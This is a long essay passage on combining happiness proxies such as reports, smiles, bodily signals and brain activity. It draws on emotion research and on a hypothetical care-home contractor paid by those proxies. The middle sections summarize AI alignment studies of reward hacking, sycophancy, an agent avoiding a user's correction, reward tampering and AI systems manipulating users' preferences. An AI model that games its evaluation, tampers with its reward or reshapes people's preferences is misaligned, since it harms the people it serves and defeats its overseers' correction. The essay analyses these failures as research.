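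A critic of hedonism would say that the pill can give the postman pleasure and still leave him badly off, since he may no longer mind that his daughter has stopped visiting. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues that economists are wrong to treat pleasure as the goal of human behaviour. According to Sacco, bursts of dopamine help an organism learn by signalling the difference between expected and received reward, and manufacturers exploit this system with addictive products. Organisms aim at stability and health, Sacco argues, and people also seek things like meaning, autonomy and connection. This is a reason to distrust a dopamine signal as a proxy for pleasure, but a weaker objection to hedonism, which is a claim about what is good for people, while Sacco's argument is mostly about what drives them.

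No one can settle this dispute by looking at the proxies. The pill and the implant produce the same numbers, so even telling them apart requires knowing what the contractor did and how it works.

### Effort moves to what people measure

The critic complains partly that the fee ignores things that matter, such as the daughter's visits. The standard economic analysis of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. Tampering was also a problem, and in 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test.

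In their model, an agent chooses a list of efforts t, and noisy signals give some information about those efforts. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each signal. If α is the list of rates, the employer chooses it to maximize

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

Here B is the benefit to the employer, C is the cost of the effort to the agent, r measures the agent's dislike of risk, and Σ describes the noise in the signals. The last term is the loss from making the agent's pay depend on luck. But the agent chooses t to maximize expected pay minus C, which does not include B. Work that benefits the employer without affecting any signal therefore brings the agent no extra pay.

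Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for the agent's attention. If nobody can measure companionship, a large bonus for the postman's comfort may do more harm than a flat fee. They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. The home might pay a caterer by results and put the staff who keep residents company on a salary.

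*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this analysis to AI agents. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the principal's own goals. If a dimension has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. For a dimension outside the evaluation, r is 0, so the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

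Suppose comfort and companionship matter equally, with w = 1 for each, and quality grows with the square root of effort, so the best division of effort is half and half. If the evaluation covers only comfort, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent gives comfort a weight of 1 and companionship a weight of 0.5. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight here, so comfort gets 80% and companionship 20%. Wang and Huang prove in general that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension that the evaluation misses, and usually puts in less. Overall value is always below the best attainable. The theorem doesn't imply that the evaluation is worse than having none.

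Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by its true weight. Their example is sycophancy. If human raters find it hard to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, an AI system trained on their ratings puts too much effort into pleasing and too little into accuracy. The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but they go too far when they say that an index below 1 means too little effort on a measured dimension, because effort depends on the relative weights. If r for comfort fell to 0.8, comfort's index would be 0.9, and it would still get about 76% of the effort.

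Measuring more dimensions helps in this model, but the agent's abilities may grow faster than the measurements. Wang and Huang assume that pairs of tools add dimensions, as well as individual tools, since a medicine and a glass of wine may each be safe alone but dangerous together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools add at least 5,050. An evaluator who measures five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the 55 dimensions but 10% of the 5,050. Wang and Huang acknowledge that correlations between dimensions reduce the problem. If comfort and companionship tend to improve together, working on one partly improves the other.

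They also argue that one overall score covers only one dimension, however complex the evaluator, which would count against combining four proxies into one number. But the agent in their own model maximizes a single weighted sum, and what matters is which dimensions that sum includes.

The analysis so far takes the measurements as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start putting effort into degrading the evaluation because honest work brings diminishing returns. There might then be a range in which a more capable agent leaves its principal worse off. They offer a partial argument but no proof. The care home example shows a simpler way this could happen. A contractor that knows no pharmacology has to give residents a better life to score well, but its good record is little evidence of what it will do once it learns about the pill.

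### Tampering with the source of reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an AI agent can interfere with the process that rewards it. The agent can change the reward function, as when the contractor persuades the manager to drop the brain scan from the fee. It can also change the function's inputs, as when it holds a photograph of a smiling postman in front of the camera.

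Their method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. The designer can therefore rule the incentive out if there is no such path, but finding a path doesn't show that the incentive exists.

One of their examples is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or change the reward settings itself. A standard optimal agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function doesn't tamper with the settings to get easy rewards. But if it also foresees that a correction would change its later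 behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks, so the mistake remains.

Another of their designs does better. The agent works out what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and acts on that reward function. In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, so the agent infers that the user would have asked for diamonds and collects them. In the care home, the contractor would judge the pill by what the postman would have said if the contractor had only kept him company. Hibbard's simulated copy of the present-day person is a similar idea.

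The diagrams help less with the common-cause action. The path from the contractor's action to the fee has to run through the postman's brain, because a visit from his daughter also works through it. Cutting that path would remove the incentive to help him as well as the incentive to drug him. The implant counts as input tampering because it changes how the readings relate to his pleasure, but the upstream pill doesn't, since the readings still track his pleasure correctly. If the pill is a failure, the problem is the choice of target, and Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward.

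### Preferences that the optimizer can change

The difficulty is greater when the target is satisfaction, because the person being measured is also the judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

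Carroll and colleagues model a person who can be in several mental states, each with its own reward function for judging the AI system's actions. Bob, for example, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him some scores −100 by his present standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third. The paper proves a more general version for a person who can change from one self to another but not back. If the changed self gives higher average rewards than the system could get without changing the person, then changing the person is optimal over a long enough period, because the initial loss happens only once and the gains continue.

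They compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in which of the person's selves does the judging.

| Objective | Who judges | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Often makes it worthwhile to change the person |
| Final reward | The last self | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The first self | Can lock in old preferences |
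| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the system | Gives up on improving the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, with no influence on preferences | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The self at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has chosen | Somebody has to choose correctly |
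| Unambiguous desirability | Every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Trusting the first self protects against manipulation only if the first self is a good judge. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. This objective can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then dislikes, scored at −10 for every step, and keeps him there.

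The last objective in the table is close to a minimum rule, but applied to a person's possible selves instead of to instruments. Every self the person could become must like the system's behaviour at least as much as inaction. Among the options that pass, the system then picks one that no other improves on for every self. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his present self objects to any conspiracy theories. The rule permits influence that all the selves welcome, which might include some good teaching. It would allow the postman the pill only if he would approve of it before taking it, while taking it and after giving it up. This seems a reasonable standard for something as drastic as a drug, but it would also block many ordinary changes that people are later glad of.

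### What a robust combination would need

Under the minimum rule, the contractor provides a better life only if no other way of raising all the proxies is cheaper. A better life costs 10 and tampering costs 16, so the remaining problem is the pill, which costs 2. Suppose the home adds a fifth proxy that doesn't depend on the postman's brain, such as a gate log of his visitors. A better life raises all five proxies, but the pill doesn't affect the log. A contractor who uses the pill now has to pay separately to raise the fifth proxy, so a better life is cheaper if that extra cost is more than 8.

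The minimum rule is essential here. If the five proxies were averaged instead, the contractor could ignore the log and raise the average by one unit for only 2.5, by giving 1.25 units of the pill.

Making the log hard to forge also isn't enough. If the contractor can bring in real visitors for 3, it will do that and add the pill, for a total of 5. The postman gets company, which is worth something, but none of the other parts of a better life. A proxy outside the brain mostly protects the thing it measures, unless the only practical way to raise it also brings those other parts. Using such a proxy also moves the target from momentary pleasure towards wider well-being. A postman who prefers solitude may take no pleasure in visitors, and a hedonist could fairly object that the log rules out real pleasure.

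Other people's testimony, such as the daughter's, is another candidate because her opinion depends on her own brain instead of her father's. But if she judges by his face and what he says on the phone, the pill will mislead her too, and her opinion will share the other proxies' error. The contractor can also influence her directly, perhaps by sending cheerful monthly reports. She is probably more useful as a witness to what the contractor does, since she may notice a new bottle of pills on the table.

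The home could also ask the postman on arrival what he would think of being drugged into contentment, and keep his answer where the contractor can't reach it, so that no later pill can change it. But he may be wrong about what he will enjoy, or come to want something else for good reasons, which are risks that Carroll and colleagues describe. Asking him again every year doesn't solve this, because if the contractor's influence has already changed him, he may endorse the change. His earlier judgement seems better suited to ruling out certain kinds of treatment than to planning his days.

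Limits on permitted means differ from the other approaches because they don't measure anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by restricting the alternatives, and that restrictions are most valuable where performance is hard to measure. Happiness is hard to measure, so this applies here. If the home bans secret drugs, a better life, which costs 10, may become the contractor's cheapest option. But if another common-cause action costs 3 and nobody thought to ban it, the contractor will choose that instead. Everitt and colleagues similarly don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

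A list of permitted means is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, although it excludes good methods that nobody has thought of yet. Deciding what to permit is hard even for familiar treatments. A rule against anything that acts directly on the brain would stop the home from giving antidepressants to a depressed resident, whose life they may improve.

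## How well reports, expressions and bodily signals agree in the laboratory

The contractor in the care home could raise the postman's four proxies one at a time or all together. Emotion researchers have measured how closely such proxies (reports, expressions and bodily signals) rise and fall together during an emotion when nobody is trying to raise them. They call this response coherence. The target in these experiments is momentary pleasure, often just amusement at a film.

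Coherence can refer to differences between people or to changes within one person. Suppose Ana rates a comedy 9 out of 10 and hardly smiles, while Ben rates it 5 and smiles often. Reports and smiles disagree when we compare Ana with Ben, but if each smiles most at the jokes they rate highest, the two measures agree well within each person. Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, prefer to study agreement within a person, because differences in how people rate and smile can hide that agreement. A care home choosing activities for one resident also needs agreement within a person, whereas a charity ranking villages needs agreement between people.

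### A five-minute film, second by second

In an often-cited experiment, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) showed 59 female American students a five-minute film three times. It had an amusing scene, a sad one, then another amusing one. The students turned a dial to report their amusement or sadness from moment to moment, and trained coders used a dial to rate the same emotions in the students' faces. Sensors recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and several heart and blood-vessel signals, which the researchers combined into one cardiovascular score.

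A person may start to sweat a few seconds after a joke, so comparing the measures at the same instant could miss a real connection. For each student and each pair of measures, the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to ten seconds in either direction. They kept the strongest correlation, with its plus or minus sign, and averaged these values across students.

| Reported feeling compared with | Amusement | Sadness |
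|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Skin conductance | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Cardiovascular score | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Facial expressions agreed closely with reported feelings for both amusement and sadness. Skin conductance rose with amusement and fell with sadness, while the cardiovascular score was weakly linked to amusement and not linked to sadness. The correlations also varied considerably between students. For sadness and skin conductance, the correlation averaged −0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it must have been positive for some students. Facial expressions and bodily signals agreed more closely in students who felt more amused, and any similar link for sadness was weaker.

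### Later studies

Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues found nine studies, including their own, that had at least 50 participants and tracked responses second by second within each person. In the American studies, the correlation between feeling and behaviour averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.74. The correlation between feeling and bodily signals averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.09 to 0.43. In a study in Cyprus, feeling correlated at 0.30 with behaviour and 0.20 with bodily signals. In a study in Japan, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.53.

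The high Japanese figure for the body depends on ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative. Saito and colleagues (2023) computed their correlations both with and without the sign. With the sign, the average correlation between felt arousal (how activated a person feels) and skin conductance was close to zero for the amusing film and no higher than 0.20 for any film. Without it, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.62, and the average for a supposedly neutral film was 0.60. The second method keeps the strongest of 21 correlations and drops any minus sign, so it gives a positive number even for two unrelated signals.

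Ignoring the sign of the correlations probably also inflates the American average. The three American studies that ignored it report average correlations between feeling and body of 0.33 to 0.43, while the three that took it into account report 0.09 to 0.29. The comparison is imperfect because the films differed and two of the three studies that ignored the sign used the same participants. Other factors bias the correlations downward. Mauss and colleagues point out that measurement error weakens any correlation, and that laboratory films evoke milder emotions than many in real life.

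Averages also hide people whose measures move in opposite directions. In a 2011 study of 125 American students watching an amusing film, the correlation between reported amusement and facial expression averaged 0.68, but individual values ranged from −0.36 to 0.92. Mauss and colleagues suggest that people with negative values may be masking unpleasant feelings with a smile. Students whose faces matched their feelings less well also had somewhat more depressive symptoms six months later (r = −0.25). This relationship is modest, but it is a concern for anyone who wants to use these proxies to help unhappy people, because the proxies may agree least in those who most need help.

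### What a smile indicates

Smiling matches amusement unusually well. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed seven studies that compared the two within each person, and the average correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. Correlations were much lower for other positive feelings. When people looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the correlation between their ratings and the activity of the main smiling muscle was 0.04 for men and 0.36 for women in one study, and about 0.30 for both sexes together in another. It was about 0.20 for sounds and 0.10 for words, and it was 0.19 when people imagined happy scenes.

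Even amusement doesn't always produce a smile. Single jokes made 57% of participants smile, and only 23% showed the fuller smile that also raises the cheeks. A clowning experimenter got that fuller smile from everyone. A camera in the care home would therefore detect the postman's enjoyment of a comedian fairly well, but his enjoyment of the garden badly. If the contractor's fee depends on smiles, the contractor will favour comedians largely regardless of whether the postman prefers them to the garden.

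Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers on facial expressions more generally. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The average effect size for how often an emotion occurred with its predicted expression was 0.13 when they counted only full expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the expression averaged 0.30. They concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

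A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), interprets the same results as robust evidence for the link. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of amusement, and studies that followed the same person over time, out of their main analysis of happiness. Including them would have raised the figures.

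The objection about amusement is a good one because those correlations are strong. The comparison with social psychology is less useful, because an effect can be large by the standards of a research field and still be too weak to base a measurement on. A correlation of 0.30 means that one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. That shows faces and feelings are connected, but someone using a camera with that accuracy to judge which of two afternoons a person enjoyed more would often be wrong.

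*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) makes the broader criticism that facial movements alone do not reliably identify particular emotions. An angry person may shout, brood in silence or give a conciliatory smile. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) therefore scored faces only as positive or negative. They showed joyful, sad, frightening and neutral videos to 148 Korean adults while software analysed their faces through a webcam. Across people, reports and expressions correlated at 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety. The correlation for sadness was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

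In a check on still images, the software's scores for joyful expressions had an agreement of 0.94 with a human rater's, so misread smiles explain little of the gap between 0.43 and perfect agreement. But participants gave their ratings only at the end of each half of the session, while looking at screenshots, so some may have misremembered how they felt. Women also smiled more than men at the joyful videos without reporting significantly more joy, so a ranking by smiles would have made the women look happier. The software also mistook some people's eyebrow shape or make-up for sadness. Choi and colleagues excluded the worst cases, but a company that scored millions of customers automatically might never notice them.

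### Signals from the body and the brain

Bodily signals would be more useful if each emotion had its own pattern, so that a wristband could distinguish joy from fear. Siegel and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns in a meta-analysis of 202 studies. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a later meta-analysis, reports that their results did not confirm that different emotions produce distinct bodily responses. It also describes earlier research that connects bodily signals to two broader dimensions of emotion. Heart rate mostly follows valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is), while skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal.

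Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, measured heart rate, pupil size and skin response while 51 participants looked at 56 emotional pictures for six seconds each. Participants also rated how pleasant and how intense their reactions were. Heart rate slowed at unpleasant pictures, and pupils widened when people felt more aroused. But a participant's pupil size did not predict their skin response to the same picture, and heart rate predicted each of the other two signals only weakly.

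Cuve and colleagues then analysed ratings and bodily signals together and found two dimensions that summarized how the measures varied. Both ratings and bodily signals contributed to one dimension, which accounted for about 29% of the variation. The other accounted for about 25%, and over 99% of it came from bodily signals. Cuve and colleagues think it resembles the orienting response, the body's general reaction to anything new or important. Such a reaction is a source of shared error when measuring happiness, because a startling advertisement could change several bodily signals at once without giving any pleasure.

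Skin conductance was related to pleasure in opposite directions in the two studies. It rose with amusement and fell with sadness during the 2005 film, but in this picture experiment, skin responses were larger when people felt worse. This is probably because the amusing scenes were more arousing than the sad ones, while the unpleasant pictures were more arousing than the pleasant ones. If a happiness score had given skin conductance a positive weight based on the film results, skin responses to the most upsetting pictures would have raised the score.

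Brain scans haven't provided a simple alternative. By 2013, more than 200 papers had used them to study emotional experience. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* reports that several meta-analyses of these papers concluded that no brain region responds both consistently and specifically to a single emotion. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* gives the example of the amygdala, which takes part in fear but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Both papers therefore looked for patterns spread across many regions.

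A computer can learn to recognize such patterns, but someone has to label which scans show happiness. If the labels come from what people say in the scanner, the computer learns to predict their reports, including any systematic errors. For example, if people politely overstate how much they enjoy a charity's film, a program trained on their answers may overstate it too. The brain signal would then seem to confirm the questionnaire as a new measure from a different family, even though the two share an error.

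### Two readings of weak agreement

Weak agreement could mean that the proxies all measure the same state badly, or that they measure different things. Emotion theorists have a similar dispute. In what Mauss and colleagues call the latent view, an emotion is a central state that produces feelings, expressions and bodily changes together. In the emergent view, no such state exists, and people call a set of responses an emotion when it resembles a familiar pattern. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a related disagreement about whether differences between instances of anger are noise around a typical pattern or part of what anger is.

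The two readings have opposite implications for combining proxies. The average American correlation between reports and behaviour is 0.49. If both measure pleasure with separate errors of equal size, each correlates at 0.70 with pleasure and the average of the two correlates at 0.81, so combining them helps. If instead the report measures pleasure perfectly and the smile perfectly measures something else, such as friendliness towards other people in the room, the report alone correlates at 1 with pleasure and the average at only 0.86. Adding the smile then makes the measure worse, and the combined score has no clear meaning.

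Each reading makes predictions that researchers can test.

| | Separate errors | Different things measured |
|---|---|---|
| Better instruments, or averaging over many readings | Agreement approaches 1 | Agreement levels off below 1 |
| Which pairs agree best | Those with the least noise | Those that measure similar things |
| Stronger emotions | Should raise agreement | May or may not raise agreement |
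| What is left after removing the common part | Random variation | Organized patterns |

Some evidence suggests that the measures have separate errors. Lang and colleagues (1993) showed people pictures and found that activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together correlated with reported unpleasantness at 0.40 in individual men and 0.29 in individual women. The correlation was 0.90 when they compared typical reactions to more and less unpleasant pictures, instead of reactions to particular pictures. For the smiling muscle and pleasantness, the correlation rose from 0.04 in men and 0.36 in women to 0.57. Much of the disagreement in single readings therefore seems to be noise. But averaging across people also removes real differences between them, so these high correlations are weak evidence of how well the measures would agree for one resident.

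A study of 44 Austrian students by Rattel and colleagues (2020) favours the other reading. The students watched 15 film clips, and their skin conductance correlated at 0.57 with how aroused they felt, but at only 0.22 with how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Noise in the skin recordings would have weakened both correlations alike. If the ratings of pleasantness were noisier than those of arousal, they should also have agreed less with the eyebrow muscle, but they agreed better (0.39, against 0.20 for arousal). The simplest explanation is that skin conductance and the eyebrow muscle measure different parts of the experience.

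Cuve and colleagues' finding that several bodily signals varied together also fits this reading, because pure noise would not produce that pattern. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger emotions bring closer agreement. Of the five studies that Mauss and colleagues discuss, two found that they do in at least some conditions, and three found no effect. In most comparisons, agreement was also about as high for neutral films as for emotional ones, though "neutral" films may not be neutral. The Japanese participants rated a film of abstract shapes about as negatively as a scene of a boy whose father has just died.

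*Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* (Laulan, Millet and Rimmele, 2026) describes a planned experiment that could show whether less reliable bodily signals weaken agreement. It will compare 40 older adults with 80 younger ones, half of whom will breathe air with only about 12% oxygen. According to one theory of ageing, bodily signals become noisier with age and so influence feelings less. Laulan and colleagues expect weaker agreement in the older group and in the low-oxygen group. Such a result would not decide between the two readings, since lack of oxygen can also make people tired and less careful in their ratings.

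Both readings are probably right, but about different pairs of measures. During amusement, reports and smiles behave much like two noisy measures of one state, so averaging them makes sense. Skin conductance seems mainly to measure arousal. Adding it to the average mixes two quantities that happen to rise together during comedies, so it would be better to keep it separate. Mauss and colleagues similarly recommend measuring several kinds of response but analysing them in pairs, and they prefer individual bodily signals to composites.

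### Agreement in people whom nobody is trying to change

Neither reading gives us reason to expect the correlations to stay the same once somebody starts looking for ways to raise the scores. If a central state drives all the proxies, the contractor's pill can act on that state, and the proxies will agree extremely well whether or not the postman's life has improved.

If there is no central state, agreement depends on the situation. Mauss and colleagues use an example from the psychologist James Coan. When a bear charges at someone in the wild, the person feels afraid, their heart races and they run, because the situation calls for all three at once. Someone looking at a bear in a zoo may feel afraid but not run or have a racing heart. In that case, the responses agree in ordinary life because certain problems keep recurring, and an optimizer that creates unusual situations can make them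 disagree without directly altering anyone's brain.

Even a small change in the situation can affect how well the measures agree. Zerwas and colleagues (2023) had 160 American women watch a film alone and also give a stressful speech to a camera, having told them that a friend and a panel of judges would see the recording of the speech. Feelings correlated with facial behaviour at 0.49 during the film and 0.17 during the speech, and with skin conductance at 0.41 and −0.01. The audience may not fully explain the difference, because talking moves the face and the speech was a harder task. But people do often manage their expressions in company, and Butler and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of only 0.13 between feelings and behaviour in conversations between strangers.

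Nobody in these experiments earned anything by smiling. A contractor whose fee depends on smiles has much more reason to produce them than a student has to impress a panel of judges. To calculate how much protection a second proxy gives, the care home therefore needs the correlation between the proxies' errors across the actions the contractor will actually try, not the 0.49 from a film experiment. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. People's measures often disagree in ordinary life, so a rule that treated every disagreement as tampering would raise many false alarms.

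## What drugs, brain stimulation and posed smiles do to several measures at once

The film experiments recorded how the measures behave when nobody interferes with them. Other researchers have told people to hide a feeling, made them hold a pen between their teeth, given them drugs or stimulated their brains, and then checked more than one measure. Their results indicate which proxies the care home's contractor could move separately and which would move together, although none of these researchers was trying to maximize a happiness score. The target is momentary pleasure, except in the studies of depression, where it is relief from symptoms over weeks or months.

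### Hidden feelings and posed smiles

In *Hiding feelings* (1997), James Gross and Robert Levenson showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 women and asked half of them to hide their feelings. That half was less expressive than the other during all three films and reported less amusement during the sad and amusing ones. But during the sad and amusing films, their hearts and blood vessels showed more sympathetic activation, the kind of arousal that prepares the body for effort or danger. This difference didn't appear during the neutral film, so the arousal probably came from holding back a feeling and not just from keeping a straight face.

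People can also change a feeling at an earlier stage by thinking differently about what they see, which is called reappraisal. Gross (1998) compared reappraisal with suppression in 120 people who watched a disgusting film. Both made people less expressive, but reappraisal reduced the disgust they felt, whereas suppression raised sympathetic activation. In *The up- and down-regulation of amusement*, a later experiment with funny film clips, reappraisal raised or lowered reported amusement, expression, heart rate and breathing together, as the researchers asked. The participants knew which result the researchers wanted, which may have influenced their ratings and smiles, but few people can change their heart rate at will.

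Reappraisal is therefore a common-cause action that doesn't require drugs or electrodes. A therapist might use it to help someone through a bad week, but a care home might also use it to persuade the postman to feel better about cold dinners.

Moving the face alone does much less. In a 1988 experiment, people reported more amusement at cartoons while holding a pen in their teeth, which forces a smile, than while holding it in their lips, which prevents one. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment, and none found a significant effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (Coles, 2017) combined 286 effect sizes from 136 studies of posed expressions. The average effect on feelings was d = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, someone who poses a smile would report more happiness than someone who doesn't about 56% of the time, compared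 with 50% by chance. The results varied a lot between studies.

A contractor who coached the postman to smile could therefore greatly increase the camera's count while barely changing the postman's questionnaire answers. The errors in the two measures aren't completely separate, though. Coles also mentions five randomized trials in which Botox injections that weaken the frowning muscles reduced symptoms of depression. Patients can often tell by looking in a mirror whether they got the real injection, so hope may explain some of the improvement.

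### Reporting more happiness than one feels

Self-reports can differ from feelings even without tampering. In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) asked people in relationships to imagine a breakup. Participants predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would feel two months later and how happy they would say they were in a survey. The predicted survey answer was on average 0.57 points higher than the predicted feeling. Of the participants, 49% expected to overstate their happiness and 13% expected to understate it. The gap was 0.49 points for the death of a loved one and close to zero for a promotion or a dream job. Among ninety people who had recently gone through a breakup, the gap was 0.61 points.

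Asking both questions in a row may suggest to people that their answers should differ, but the gap for an imagined breakup was even larger, at 0.73, when Andreoni and colleagues used only each person's first answer. They also tested whether people can predict their own dishonesty. One group flipped a coin ten times and earned ten cents for every head they reported. They reported 5.59 heads on average, although fair flips would average 5. A second group, who only read about the task, predicted that they would report 5.57. The prediction was very close, but lying for a few cents is different from hiding grief, so this result supports the happiness figures only indirectly.

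Researchers often defend happiness surveys by noting that answers correlate with smiles and with friends' opinions of how happy the person is. Andreoni and colleagues object that all these measures may share a bias. A month after a funeral, someone who tells an interviewer that they are fine is probably also smiling at the interviewer and telling their friends the same thing.

A careless contractor could profit from this pattern. If the postman overstates his happiness after a loss but accurately reports how happy treats make him, the contractor can let something bad happen, make up for it with treats, and collect a fee for more happiness than the postman feels.

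### Wanting without clear pleasure

Starting in the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients in New Orleans and let some of them control the current with a button. The best known, patient B-19, was a young man whom Heath was also trying to "cure" of homosexuality. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he pressed the button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when it ended.

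B-19's choices suggest that the stimulation felt wonderful, but it is less clear that he enjoyed it. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Kent Berridge describes him as intensely sexually aroused but expressing no delight. Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", though Heath had a stake in the treatment's success.

Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, argue that most electrodes of this kind increased wanting without liking. Their best evidence is that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat at least four times as much as normal without increasing the facial reactions that rats show to pleasant tastes. If anything, the rats gaped and shook their heads at sugar as though it were bitter. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that people may mistake strong wanting for pleasure, which could explain why some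 patients said they enjoyed the current. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test in people, because even a patient's report of pleasure doesn't count against it.

Some drugs that act on dopamine similarly change some measures more than others. L-DOPA raises dopamine levels in the brain without raising people's ratings of pleasure. Some Parkinson's patients who take high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, but they don't typically report intense pleasure. A shop that judged its customers' happiness by their purchases would rate the compulsive shoppers as very happy.

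Other drugs change several measures at once. Cocaine and amphetamine do make people feel euphoric, perhaps because they also stimulate the brain's own opioids. MDMA, or ecstasy, is probably the clearest example. People who take it typically say they feel happy and close to others. They also become more sociable, and their heart rate and blood pressure rise.

Whether a bodily proxy would detect such a drug depends on whether a higher or lower reading counts as happy. The postman's wristband gives a higher score for a calm pulse, so MDMA would lower that score while raising the scores for smiles and self-report, and the overall score would fall under the minimum rule. If the home had instead counted a fast pulse as a sign of excitement, the drug would raise all three scores. Scoring a calm pulse as happy would not detect a tranquillizer that left him relaxed and content.

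### Laughter from an electrode

Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy sometimes place electrodes in a patient's brain to find where the seizures start, and then stimulate nearby tissue to learn what it does. *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) describes a teenage girl, A.K., who smiled at a low current and laughed at a higher one. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, she also felt glee and found whatever she was looking at hysterically funny.

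*Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation* (Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman who laughed and felt amused six times over two days when doctors stimulated a different site in her brain. She said it was as if somebody were joking with her. Her laugh was so infectious that the doctors and technicians sometimes joined in, which would also have raised a happiness measure based on the people around her.

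Stimulating other sites can make people laugh without feeling amused. In *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth*, Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006) stimulated a patient's right cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner surface of the brain, and the patient smiled and laughed but felt no merriment. This is a partial, real-life version of the downstream implant.

*Probing the happy place* (Mills, 2019) cites a review of 57 surgical cases in which stimulating the cingulate cortex made five patients laugh and feel merry. In a larger analysis by the same group, 25 patients laughed, and most felt merry before they began laughing, so the feeling was probably more than a reaction to their own laughing faces.

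*Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy* (Bijanki, Manns and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of nerve fibres, in three patients with epilepsy. During stimulation, the first patient, a 23-year-old woman, smiled, laughed and said she was "so happy she could cry". Pretending to switch on the current had no effect. Her heart rate and skin conductance increased with the strength of the current, and she rated photographs of other people's faces as happier. When the researchers asked for a sad memory, she remembered her dog dying but said she didn't feel sad about it at the moment. A care home that measured only her smiles and her answers would have had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

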